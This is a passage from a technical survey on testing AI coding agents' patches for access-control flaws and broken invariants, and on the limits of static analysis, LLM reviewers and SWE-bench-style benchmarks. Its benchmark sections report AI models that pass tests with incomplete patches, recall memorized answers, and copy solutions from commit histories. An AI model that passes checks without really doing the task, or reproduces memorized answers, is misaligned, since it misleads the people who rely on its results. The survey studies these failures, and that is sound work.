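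The database often already contains part of the relation. In *BACGUARD*, Ndebugre (2026) describes a program that sits between users and a web application and blocks requests that the application should have refused. It identifies a record's owner by following foreign keys, the columns that link a row in one table to a row in another. It needs the owner because a request for somebody else's record can look exactly like a legitimate one. On a deliberately vulnerable application, a conventional web firewall blocked 40% of attacks and 25% of harmless requests. The version of BACGUARD that uses a language model only for unclear cases blocked all 150 attacks and none of the harmless requests. Those 150 attacks were five scenarios repeated 30 times, so the result is stronger evidence that ownership data helps than that BACGUARD would block new attacks. Ndebugre also notes that complex cases may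 need policy information that the program cannot reconstruct.

The relation defines what users may do, but the code has to enforce it on every access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It applies during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. In the invoicing service, a user might reach an invoice through the web page, the CSV export, a scheduled email or the support console, so the code must check authority on all four paths.

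An unchecked path doesn't always produce a forbidden result. An accountant who uses one to mark her own company's invoice as paid has done nothing wrong. To expose the missing check, the tester has to send a forbidden request along that path, and so needs a list of all the paths. The list can be long. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of web applications for *ABSENTIA*, a system for finding access-control flaws. Those applications have a median of 220 routes, or addresses that accept requests.

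### A missing check and a wrong check

A path may contain a check and still be unsafe, because the check may concern the wrong user, resource, role or scope. Consider this function:

```python
def get_invoice(db, user, company_id, invoice_id):
    require_member(user, company_id)
    return db.query(Invoice).filter(Invoice.id == invoice_id).one()
```

The code checks that the user belongs to the company in the request, then fetches the invoice without checking that it belongs to the same company. A user from company 1 can therefore send `company_id=1` with the id of an invoice from company 2 and receive the invoice. A published vulnerability in Kanboard, a project-management program, was similar. BACGUARD blocks that attack by checking that the requested file belongs to the requested project.

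To expose a breach, a tester needs a request that the code accepts even though the user doesn't have permission to make it. If the code has no check, any forbidden request will expose the error. If the check is wrong, the tester needs a forbidden request that the check accepts. In the example, a request for company 2 and its invoice wouldn't work, because `require_member` would reject it. The request has to combine the id of a company the user belongs to with the id of another company's invoice.

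The tester should also send requests that the user has permission to make, because a patch that rejects every request satisfies the relation but makes the service useless.

Bulk endpoints, which act on many records in one request, must check permission for each record. Code that checks only the first id will pass any test whose list contains only the user's own invoices, so the test lists should mix permitted and forbidden ids in different positions. The relation allows the service either to reject the whole request or to process the permitted part. The corrected CSV export silently leaves out other companies' invoices, while another service might return an error. A hidden test should accept either behavior unless the codebase already has a convention.

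Permissions are difficult to check in background jobs because nobody is logged in when they run. Suppose an accountant schedules a weekly export of invoices and then moves to a job without access to them. If the program checks the background job's own account, which can read everything, the export will continue. The owners have to decide whose permission counts and whether it must hold when the accountant schedules the export or every time the export runs. Saltzer and Schroeder advise being skeptical about remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. They also point out that withdrawing access while someone is using a file can seriously disrupt their work. A test of the stricter policy, which requires the accountant to have permission at every run, schedules the export, removes the accountant's permission and then runs the job.

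Some permissions apply to a single field. A clerk might be allowed to edit an invoice's memo but not its total. If the program copies every field from the request into the stored record, the clerk can change the total by adding a `total` field that the web form doesn't show. Security engineers call this mass assignment. In Ndebugre's experiment, a guard that relied on a single language-model agent blocked 83% of attacks but failed to block a mass assignment that gave the user extra privileges. The tester should send the extra field directly and check the stored row, because an ordinary test of the form won't include it.

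Reads need field-level tests too. A clerk may have permission to open an invoice but not to see the accountant's private notes. The program might return those notes even if the web page doesn't display them, so the tester has to inspect the complete response. Ndebugre studied nine kinds of access-control failure, and BACGUARD used a language model to decide cases of only one kind, leaks in the response.

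### Legal state changes

The table of invoice statuses in the invoicing example defines a transition relation, the set *T* of allowed changes:

*T* = {(draft, sent), (draft, void), (sent, paid), (sent, void)}

For any consecutive statuses *x* and *y* in an invoice's history, either *x* = *y* or (*x*, *y*) must be in *T*. A change may also have a guard, a condition that must hold when it happens. For example, the owners might allow an invoice to become paid only if the recorded payments equal its total. The tester needs the invoice's earlier statuses to check the rule, because a draft invoice looks normal unless the tester knows that it was paid yesterday.

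Programming-language researchers have long studied a similar idea called typestate. *Typestate* (Strom and Yemini, 1986) distinguishes an object's type, which determines the operations a program may ever perform on it, from its typestate, which determines which of those operations are legal in a particular context. *Effective Typestate Verification in the Presence of Aliasing* (Fink, Yahav and colleagues, 2007) represents such rules as a finite automaton, a set of states connected by operations, in which an illegal operation leads to an error state. In the paper's example, a Java program must connect a network socket before reading from it. For an invoice, "send" leads from draft to sent, but from paid to the error state.

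Fink and colleagues analyzed Java programs without running them and verified correct use at 93% of the places where such an error could occur. Their analysis excluded concurrency, where several operations overlap in time. Invoice statuses are harder to verify because they remain in the database between requests and several processes may change them at once.

A single execution can prove that a program makes an illegal state change. This is possible because, as Clarkson and Schneider describe, an observer can detect the bad event in finite time and no later event can undo it. If an invoice goes from paid to draft, the rule is broken even if the program changes the status back a second later. By contrast, no finite run can disprove "every sent invoice is eventually paid or voided", because the payment might still arrive.

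The tester has to record every status change, not just the first and last statuses. An invoice that goes from paid to draft and back to paid appears unchanged at the end. An invoice that starts as a draft and ends as paid may have followed the legal route through sent or skipped that status.

Simultaneous payments show why the status alone may be insufficient. Suppose a customer owes $100 and submits the payment form twice:

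1. Both requests read the invoice and find that its status is sent.
2. One request records a payment of $100 and sets the status to paid.
3. The other request, still relying on its earlier read, also records $100 and sets the status to paid.

The status history is sent, paid, paid. *T* allows this because the last step doesn't change the status, but the customer has paid twice. The owners need another invariant, such as "recorded payments never exceed the invoice total". If one request pays the invoice while the other voids it, the history may be sent, void, paid, which *T* forbids. Both requests checked the status before either changed it, so the second acted on an outdated status.

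The program can avoid this by checking and changing the status in one database operation:

```sql
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'paid' WHERE id = 12 AND status = 'sent';
```

Only one of the two requests can change the row. The program must record the payment in the same transaction, and only if the update succeeded. To test this, the tester holds each request at the point of payment until both have reached it. One run is still enough to prove a breach, but an ordinary test that sends one request after the other won't produce it.

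Direct database updates bypass any checks in the application's code. Suppose an agent's patch includes a script that sets the status of every invoice without a sending date to draft. Some old invoices may be paid but have no sending date because the company imported them from another system. The script would change these paid invoices to drafts without calling the function that normally changes statuses. The tester should compare the stored rows before and after the script runs, using data that includes such invoices.

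If the owners allow authorized corrections, they have to define "final" more precisely. Suppose an accountant records a payment on the wrong invoice. The owners might keep that invoice as paid and add a separate correcting entry, or they might allow a change from paid back to sent, with a guard that requires a senior accountant's approval and a written reason. In the second case, (paid, sent) belongs in *T*, but the change is legal only if the guard is satisfied. The test therefore has to record who made the change and why, as well as the two statuses.

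The following table applies these definitions to the invoicing service.

| Rule | Formal shape | Smallest evidence of a breach | Test data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant isolation: reads | States that agree on A's data give A the same answers to the same requests | Two runs with different answers to A, or one run in which B's planted record appears | Two companies; identical data for A; an invoice of B's with two different totals or a unique customer name |
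| Tenant isolation: writes | A request from B leaves A's data unchanged | One request from B that changes a row belonging to A | Invoices from both companies; A's invoice ids in B's requests; A's rows before and after |
| Authorization | permitted(*user*, *action*, *resource*) is true just before every operation | One run in which a clerk marks an invoice as paid | A clerk and an accountant in one company; a user from another company; mixed lists and mismatched ids |
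| Complete mediation | Every path to an operation contains the required check | One forbidden request that succeeds on any path | A list of all paths, including exports and background jobs; a forbidden request for each path |
| Legal state changes | Consecutive statuses are equal or form a pair in *T*, and any guard holds | One run in which an invoice changes from paid to draft | Invoices in every status; a log of each change; overlapping payments; old imported records |

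## Why checks on code patterns miss these errors

A behavioural test of tenant isolation takes work, because somebody has to create two companies, add records and list every way to reach an invoice. It takes less work to run a surface-pattern evaluation, which checks the text of a patch for features such as a known dangerous call, a missing standard guard or similarity to a reference patch. But these features can't show whether code breaks a rule specific to one application, because that depends on what the application's owners intended.

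### The same code under two policies

This function returns an invoice to any user who has logged in:

```python
@login_required
def show_invoice(db, invoice_id):
    invoice = db.query(Invoice).filter(Invoice.id == invoice_id).one()
    return to_json(invoice)
```

Duarte and colleagues use a similar function as an example in *ABSENTIA*. If each invoice belongs to one account, any customer can read everybody else's invoices. If invoices are shared documents, the code is correct as it stands. The argument against surface patterns follows from this:

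1. A surface-pattern evaluation gives the same verdict whenever it reads the same text.
2. The function's text is the same in both applications.
3. The function is correct in one application and wrong in the other.
4. Therefore the evaluation is wrong about at least one of them.

A language model can answer differently each time it reads the same text, but this variation is random, so it doesn't help the model tell the two applications apart.

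The argument doesn't establish how often the evaluation will be wrong. If most applications keep invoices private, a tool that always flags this function will usually be right about invoices, but it will also flag product pages and public calendars that look up records in the same way. GCVE's copy of MITRE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a catalogue of software flaws, notes that some functions are open to every user and need no authorization check.

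Whether the argument applies also depends on how much text the evaluation reads. The two applications probably differ somewhere, for instance in whether the invoice table has an `account_id` column. An evaluation that reads the table definition could give two different verdicts, and the argument would no longer apply. But it would have to infer the application's policy from the evidence, which takes more than matching a pattern. For an unrecorded rule, such as the finance director's promise about void invoices, even the two complete repositories could be identical, so the argument applies however much the evaluation reads.

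An evaluation can also avoid the problem by reporting the circumstances in which an assumption fails, instead of judging whether the code is wrong. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) describes CREED, a prompt that asks a model to list the assumptions behind a function and when each fails. In one example, a function cancels a payment after checking only the payment's status and the website it belongs to. The model reports that another user of the same site could cancel the payment, which is true whatever the owners want. It also judges the underlying assumption unreasonable by general security standards, which would be wrong for a site whose staff are all allowed to cancel payments.

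Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, measured how often a function's text is enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. They took 300 functions labeled as vulnerable in three popular datasets and confirmed that 151 were. None of the 151 could be judged without information from outside the function. Yet 88% of the 81 papers they surveyed on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning defined the task as judging a function from its text alone. They also trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it scored about as well as the leading detectors. High scores on these datasets are therefore poor evidence that a detector identifies the flaw itself. Many of the flaws were memory errors, so the study doesn't estimate how often detectors miss data leaks between customers.

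### Why SQL injection is different

In SQL injection, an attacker types text that changes a database command. Suppose the invoicing service has a search page that pastes the user's search words straight into the command:

```python
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE memo LIKE '%{q}%'")
```

A user can type characters that end the search and add instructions. The standard fix is to send the search words separately, as data that the database never interprets as part of the command.

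The rule behind the repair is that untrusted input must never be able to alter a command. This rule holds in almost every application, so a tool's developers can write it once for each language. They list the functions that read input and the functions that run commands, and the tool searches for unsafe paths between them. Security engineers call this taint analysis.

The leaky CSV export passes such a check. Its query library sends the invoice ids as data, so they can't change the command, but they can still select another company's rows. The export lacks a condition, and whether that is an error depends on the rest of the application. The database might already hide other companies' rows, or a function that runs before every request might reject their ids. Before reporting a missing check, a tool would have to confirm that no such protection exists. Duarte and colleagues observe that a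 rule that can't do this can only report every place where the program looks up a record by id.

### Static-analysis rules and missing guards

Static-analysis tools examine code without running it. Duarte and colleagues tested two of the best known, CodeQL and Semgrep, on BAC-Bench, their benchmark of broken access control. The benchmark contains 30 published security advisories from 2025 or later, covering 25 open-source web applications. Each advisory comes with the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code, and a security researcher checked every case. A separate benchmark study, *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), covers repairing these flaws rather than finding them.

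CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the 30 flaws. Semgrep produced 6,398 findings on the vulnerable versions. Only 66 were in a relevant file or route, and none of those described the flaw.

Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, found much the same on 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. They ran CodeQL on all but the Go programs, and it flagged nothing. Semgrep flagged 17.1% of the vulnerable versions and 16.2% of the repaired ones, averaged over 35 repositories, so its rules were evidently matching something other than the flaw.

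These results partly reflect which rules exist. Yang and colleagues note that none of the CodeQL queries they ran checks access to individual objects, because CodeQL's query for that problem covers only C#. An obvious response is to write a rule of this kind for each framework.

A rule like the C# query has to make assumptions about who may open which records. The documentation for CodeQL's *Insecure Direct Object Reference* query gives three examples of safe code: one compares the comment's author with the current user, one calls the framework's authorization service, and one restricts the function to users with the `admin` role. The last is safe only if administrators may open every record. In the invoicing service, `admin` might mean the administrator of one customer company. The same check would then let that person read every other company's invoices.

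A check can also be present but ineffective. Yang and colleagues found 112 previously unknown access-control flaws in popular applications. Only 40 had no check at all. In 41, the code checked the wrong object. The rest included checks that trusted an identity supplied by the attacker or didn't stop requests that failed them.

Coding agents make similar mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports a trial by the security company DryRun in which Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT 5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each built two applications. Every codebase contained code to limit the rate of requests, but no agent had connected it to the application. A search for that code by name would find it in every codebase, even though it wasn't limiting any requests. DryRun sells the scanner that produced these findings, so its overall error rates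 need independent confirmation.

Liu and Böhme examined 50 recent vulnerabilities to see whether improved rules could catch them, assuming an ideal static analyser. A general pattern could describe 29 of them, although for seven of these somebody would first have to label the relevant inputs and operations. No general pattern fitted the other 21, which depended on matters such as the application's authorization policy or whether a check was adequate.

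A rule written for one project can catch errors that a general rule misses. The invoicing team could forbid any use of `db.query(Invoice)` outside `visible_invoices`, and a simple text search would catch the leaky export. This works because a person has already worked out the policy and written it into the rule. A company with shared invoices wouldn't use this rule. It also can't help an evaluator who doesn't yet know what the project relies on, and it would still accept a call to `visible_invoices` with the wrong user.

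### Likeness to a reference patch

Some evaluations compare the agent's code with a patch known to be correct. This partly escapes the same-text argument, because the reference patch belongs to one application and reflects its policy. The reference for an application with shared invoices would contain no ownership condition. The weakness is that similar text can behave differently:

```python
# Reference patch
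rows = db.query(Invoice).filter(
    Invoice.id.in_(ids), Invoice.tenant_id == user.tenant_id).all()

# Nearly identical, but unsafe
rows = db.query(Invoice).filter(
    Invoice.id.in_(ids), Invoice.tenant_id == request.tenant_id).all()

# Very different, but safe
rows = [inv for inv in visible_invoices(db, user) if inv.id in ids]
```

In the unsafe version, `request.tenant_id` comes from the customer's request, so a customer can name any company. A score based on shared text would rank this version above the safe one.

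Yang and colleagues created such errors by taking 33 repairs of access-control flaws and making one small change to each so that the original attack worked again. They weakened the required permission in 20 repairs, made the program check someone other than the caller in 4, and made it log the failed check and continue in 9. All 33 still closely resemble the correct repairs.

### A model asked whether the code looks wrong

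A language model can detect more than a fixed rule can, but it can also accept code because it resembles a proper check. Yang and colleagues found an example in a business-intelligence platform, in a function that deletes access tokens, the credentials that other programs use to connect. Before deleting a token, the function creates a record describing it and uses a permission library to check whether the caller may delete it. But the function sets the record's owner to the caller's own id instead of the owner listed in the stored token. The library therefore always approves the request, and the program deletes whichever token the request named, even if it belongs to someone else.

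DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reported no authorization flaws when asked to look for them in this code. When asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the useless check. Across the 69 pairs, it flagged 46.7% of the vulnerable versions and 11.1% of the repaired ones.

A reviewer often needs more context, but also has to work out what the extra code implies. The model already had the functions that the token code calls, and that wasn't enough. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) likewise reports that adding surrounding code alone doesn't effectively overcome the limits of judging one function at a time.

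In Yang and colleagues' own system, FLINT, a model lists every access to stored data and every check that supposedly protects it. An ordinary program then traces each value in the check to its origin, which may be the caller, the request or a stored record, and tests whether the check applies on every path to the data. FLINT treats an access as safe only if the program confirms the check. It flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, but also 27.2% of the repaired ones.

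This tracing can show that a check concerns the wrong invoice, but not whether invoices are supposed to be private. On five complete applications, FLINT reported a definite problem in 49% of the functions that handle requests. Yang and colleagues read all 24 findings in one of its strongest categories. Eight were real or plausible, seven had little impact, and nine were not flaws. In five of those nine, the access was open by design.

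### How ABSENTIA infers what each route must guarantee

ABSENTIA (Duarte et al., October 2026) tries to recover the policy from the application itself. Its agents, which use the open-weight model MiniMax-2.5, read the source code but never run the application.

1. **Profile the application.** An agent inspects the folders, dependencies and imports to identify the framework, the database and the login system. It also works out how the application decides who may see which records, for example by ownership or by role.
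2. **Map the routes.** Two agents independently work out which expressions this application uses to declare a route, read a request, query the database and identify the caller. An ordinary program searches the code for all of these expressions and builds a graph linking each route to its handler (the function that answers requests), its checks and its database queries.
3. **Examine each route.** An agent reads the handler and follows its calls into the rest of the code. It lists the properties the route should guarantee and finds the code that is supposed to enforce each one. It then tries to describe a request that the route would accept but the property forbids.
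4. **Combine routes.** Another agent looks for harmful combinations, such as one route that stores a file under any name the user chooses and another that serves stored files without checking them.

For `show_invoice`, the agent might infer the property "only the account that owns an invoice may read it". A request from one account with the id of another account's invoice would violate this property. The finding has to state the property, the relevant lines, the request, any preconditions and the effect that would demonstrate the violation. If the rest of the code indicated that accounts share invoices, the agent should infer a different property and report nothing. The correct result for the same handler can therefore differ between applications.

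A report counted as a detection only if it described the flaw in the advisory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether it did, and a human agreed in 81 of 85 cases. Paired scoring also required the tool not to report the flaw in the repaired version. Claude Opus 4.8 checked a sample of all the reports against the code.

| Method | Flaws found, of 30 | Found under paired scoring | Average reports per case | Reports confirmed by the model |
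|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 | 0 | not given | not given |
| Semgrep | 0 | 0 | 213 | not given |
| Unstructured agent | 3 | 3 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent per route, no stated properties | 18 | not given | 119 | 40.5% |
| ABSENTIA | 19 | 17 | 77 | 50.8% |

The unstructured agent ran on the same model and could take up to 200 turns to audit each repository. It used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it ended the audit by declaring it finished. These applications have so many routes that it probably never examined most of them closely.

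Giving each route its own agent raised the number of flaws found from three to 18, which was nearly all the improvement. Requiring the agent to state properties and construct a violating request added only one more, a difference no larger than the variation between runs, but cut the number of reports by a third. It is unclear whether this requirement also made the reports more accurate. A security reviewer who checked a sample without seeing the model's verdicts confirmed 42% of ABSENTIA's reports and 43% of those from the version without stated properties.

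The ablation therefore supports systematic reading more strongly than the explicit search for violations. Inferring the policy may still be necessary, because the agents in the simpler version could also read the data model and the surrounding code, and they may have inferred the same properties without writing them down.

ABSENTIA missed 11 flaws. For three of them, its map didn't include the vulnerable route, and for the other eight, an agent read the route but didn't report the flaw. Results also varied when Duarte and colleagues ran eight of the smaller cases five times each. An average run found 68% of the flaws, but only 50% turned up in all five runs.

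A complete audit cost a median of $44 and at most $316, or about $0.20 per route. After a code change, ABSENTIA can reuse its verdict on any route whose files are all unchanged. This avoided rechecking a median of 37% of routes, but in eight of the 30 cases it avoided none.

### Whether a stronger reviewer is enough

Duarte and colleagues' results do not show that a better model would need less direction. When they gave Claude Sonnet 5 the 27 vulnerable routes that ABSENTIA had mapped, it reported 22 of the flaws, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5, a difference within the variation between runs. Sonnet 5 recovered none of the three routes missing from the map.

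Agents do much better when they are told which endpoint to check. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code and the Codex CLI, both running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the whole repository and the name of one endpoint. Claude Code flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the repaired one in 79.6% of pairs, and the Codex CLI did so in 74.3%, compared with 62.8% for FLINT. Both agents found the token flaw that the model had missed when given only an extract of the code. Of the 31 altered repairs on which every method gave an answer, Claude Code flagged 27, the Codex CLI flagged 30, and the model with the extract flagged 14.

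Reviewing a patch resembles grading a coding agent more than auditing a whole application does, because the reviewer can start from the patch. This helps less if the patch changes a shared function such as `visible_invoices`, because the change can affect routes in files that the patch doesn't touch.

Results from Semgrep, which sells a competing product, also suggest that finding the right code is a large part of the problem. In *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), Claude Code and Codex were given only simple prompts, and between them found 15 real flaws and produced 93 false alarms. In a 2026 comparison, Semgrep reported that 80.1% of the findings by Anthropic's Mythos were correct, compared with 57.5% for its own system, which combines rules with a model. But Semgrep's system found more than four times as many of the known flaws.

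A capable agent with access to the repository can replace the pattern check by reading the callers, the data model and similar functions, and inferring what the application permits. It can still fail if the evidence is missing. In one file-sharing program, users who may not download a file may not share it either. CREED missed a flaw there because that rule was specific to the program. Liu and Böhme conclude that owners need to supply the policy to such systems.

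### What pattern checks are still good for

Pattern checks remain useful for code that is wrong in nearly every application. Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA and several other tools on the injection cases in the OWASP Benchmark, a set of artificial test programs. They scored each tool by the share of vulnerable cases it flagged minus the share of safe cases it flagged. On Java, CodeQL scored 0.49 and ABSENTIA 0.37, because ABSENTIA flagged every vulnerable case but also 62% of the safe ones. On Python, CodeQL did much worse, and ABSENTIA had the highest score, 0.43. How well fixed rules like CodeQL's work therefore depends on how well their developers have covered the language.

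Static rules also take almost no compute to run and return the same findings every time. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) explains why the company's security agent doesn't start from a static-analysis report, but still recommends static analysis for enforcing coding standards and catching known patterns at scale. Once a team knows that every invoice query must use `visible_invoices`, a static rule can check every later patch for queries that bypass it.

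Reviewers can also use patterns to find where to look. ABSENTIA builds its map from text searches, although agents first choose the search terms for each application. In the invoicing service, a search for `Invoice` queries would list every place that reads invoices, including the export. Reviewing those places or testing them with two companies could then show which ones leak.

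## What passing a benchmark's tests shows

A test runs the program, so it can tell apart two pieces of code that look almost the same, but only in the situations its author set up.

### What the regression tests protect

The pass-to-pass tests in SWE-bench and its successors check that older behaviour still works. They protect an unwritten rule only if a developer has written a test for it, that test exercises code the patch affects, and the benchmark runs it. For example, an isolation test on the invoice list wouldn't catch a leak in the export.

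A benchmark keeps only the tests that the developers' fix passes. If that fix broke a tested rule, the benchmark drops the test, and an agent can break the same rule without penalty. This is the right outcome if the developers meant to change the rule, but not if they made a mistake.

A task may have no pass-to-pass tests. Yao and colleagues describe one such task from SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench with larger changes. The agent had to make the music server Navidrome record the image files available for each album, and the task description explicitly required a new database column. GPT-5.6 Sol added the field to the program's album record but never created the column. The patch passed the one test the benchmark ran, whose only changed assertion checked that a folder scan finds `cover.jpg`. Navidrome's repository already contained tests that fail on this patch with the message "no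 such column", but the benchmark didn't select them.

### Stated requirements that passing patches break

The Navidrome case comes from TestJack, the October 2026 audit that refuted 34.4% of the passing attempts it examined. Each refutation rests on a witness, a test that anyone can run again. Let *R*[*G*] be the repository with the reference solution and *R*[*s*] the repository with the agent's patch. A test *t* is a witness against *s* if

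*t* checks a requirement of the task, *t*(*R*[*G*]) = pass and *t*(*R*[*s*]) = fail.

To find one, an agent running GPT-5.5 splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover. It also looks for code in the patch that those tests never execute and for signs of cheating, such as expected values copied into the program. It then writes a test for each suspected fault and runs it on both versions. A second agent compares each test with the task description, without relying on the reference solution, and rejects any test that checks for something the task didn't require.

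| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Resolved before audit | Resolved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

The first two rows describe GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort in a minimal harness, with two attempts per task. The other rows pool attempts by several 2026 models from the Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini families, so they can't be used to rank the models. DeepSWE's designers wrote its tests by hand to avoid the weak tests that other benchmarks take from pull requests, but DeepSWE still has one of the highest refutation rates.

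The exact rates depend on what the auditor counts as a requirement rather than a free choice. Yao and colleagues also tried a smaller audit that examines only a few attempts per task and runs the resulting witnesses on all the others. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon combined, the smaller audit refuted 64% of passing attempts, compared with 43% for the full audit, and the full audit agreed with only about half of the smaller audit's refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

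The audit doesn't check rules that appear only in the code. It also discards any test that the reference solution fails, so it misses rules that the developers themselves broke. The share of passing patches that break an unwritten rule could be higher or lower than 34.4%.

### What maintainers reject

Maintainers know many of a project's unwritten rules, so they can judge aspects of a patch that tests built from a task description can't check. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the SWE-bench grader. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

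The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' rate was on average 24 percentage points below the grader's, and about half the passing patches would not have been merged.

This is much worse than the 7.6% that TestJack refuted on the same benchmark, but the two studies measured different things. METR's maintainers could reject a patch for verbose code or for ignoring the project's standards, neither of which necessarily changes how the program runs. The models were also older, and each had one attempt with no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor normally would. Maintainers could also reject a patch because it didn't work properly or damaged other code, and these faults are closer to a broken invariant.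 But METR didn't record whether such a fault broke an unwritten rule, so the review can't show how often patches broke one either.

Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCode*, identify broken rules, including unwritten ones, as a type of coding error. OmniCode is a benchmark of 1,794 tasks that include fixing bugs and writing tests. For the test-writing tasks, they collected "bad patches", plausible but wrong attempts to resolve an issue, and had a language model sort 100 of them by type of error. Some patches "break explicit or implicit invariants or requirements", for example by saving related changes in several steps when they must succeed or fail together. Another type of bad patch removes a safeguard, such as a check that a user's account is active.

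The model put a significant number of the bad patches in the first of these categories. But most of the bad patches were failed attempts by small models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4.1-nano, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made others by inserting bugs into correct code. Sonwane and colleagues also kept only patches that were demonstrably wrong. Their sample shows that models make this kind of error, but it doesn't show how often patches with such errors pass a benchmark's tests.

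### Failing patches that are correct, and passes from memory

A benchmark can also fail a correct solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose these tasks because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them (about 82).

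In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test file imports a function, `get_annotation`, that the task never names, so a correct fix that uses another name crashes the test. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description left out. For example, a change to the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues, and the benchmark tests all three but describes only one.

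The SymPy description doesn't include any instruction to fix the two other bugs. A benchmark will have the same problem if it adds hidden tests for unwritten rules without checking that an agent can work out those rules from what it is given.

OpenAI also found that models had memorized some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks, and for some tasks each model could reproduce the developers' fix or exact wording from the description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later release of Django had introduced it. The developers' fix usually respects a codebase's unwritten rules, so a model that has memorized the fix can preserve a rule without having inferred it from the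 code.

By then, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a research group's results page for the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the scores of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. (OpenAI doesn't name the models behind either pair of scores.)

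OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers most often chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

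### SusVibes: generic security rules that the task omits

Two benchmarks come closer to measuring whether agents follow rules beyond the requested feature. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, in which agents build 200 features in real Python projects and separate tests check function and security.

Each task begins with a commit in which developers fixed a security flaw. Zhao and colleagues take the version just before the fix, have one agent delete the flawed feature, and have another write a request to rebuild it. The project's existing tests, 69 per task on average, check whether the rebuilt feature works, and the tests developers added with the fix, about four per task, check whether it is secure.

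Before accepting a task, Zhao and colleagues confirm that the original flawed version passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, and that the repaired version passes both. The flawed version serves as a known-bad patch, which has no equivalent in SWE-bench, and shows that the two sets of tests measure different things.

| Model and harness | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
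| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent | 61.0% | 10.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenHands | 49.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenHands | 21.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, OpenHands | 53.5% | 9.0% |

In the first row, 83% of the working solutions were insecure. In the last two rows, Gemini 3 Pro built more than twice as many working features as its predecessor, but the number that were both working and secure hardly changed. A rising functional score is therefore poor evidence that a model is getting better at following rules. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

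The rules in SusVibes are generic and correspond to 77 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration. The feature request doesn't state them, though every prompt ends with a general reminder about security. In one task, an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote the Django function that checks a password. Its version returned at once if the account had no usable password, so a login attempt on such an account took less time than one with a username that didn't exist. An attacker could use the difference to discover valid usernames. A security engineer would know to avoid this in any login system without studying Django's code.

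Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had also built insecurely, so the 10.5% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. The security tests come from one developer's repair, so some might reject a different but safe solution, as OpenAI found with functional tests.

Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid didn't raise the score. With that hint, a larger share of the working solutions from Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent were secure, but fewer solutions worked (56.0%), and the share that passed both sets of tests stayed at 10.5%. A type of weakness is much vaguer than a rule such as "every invoice query must use `visible_invoices`", so this result doesn't show that stating an exact rule would also fail.

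### Constraint decay: structural rules that the task states

*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) covers the opposite case, in which the agent receives its rules in writing. In each of 80 tasks, the agent builds the server for a blogging site from scratch. Every task requires the same behaviour, which is checked by 291 assertions. The tasks differ in which of eight web frameworks the agent must use and in how many structural rules it must follow. These rules may require code in four layers with dependencies in one direction only, a particular database, or a particular library for database access.

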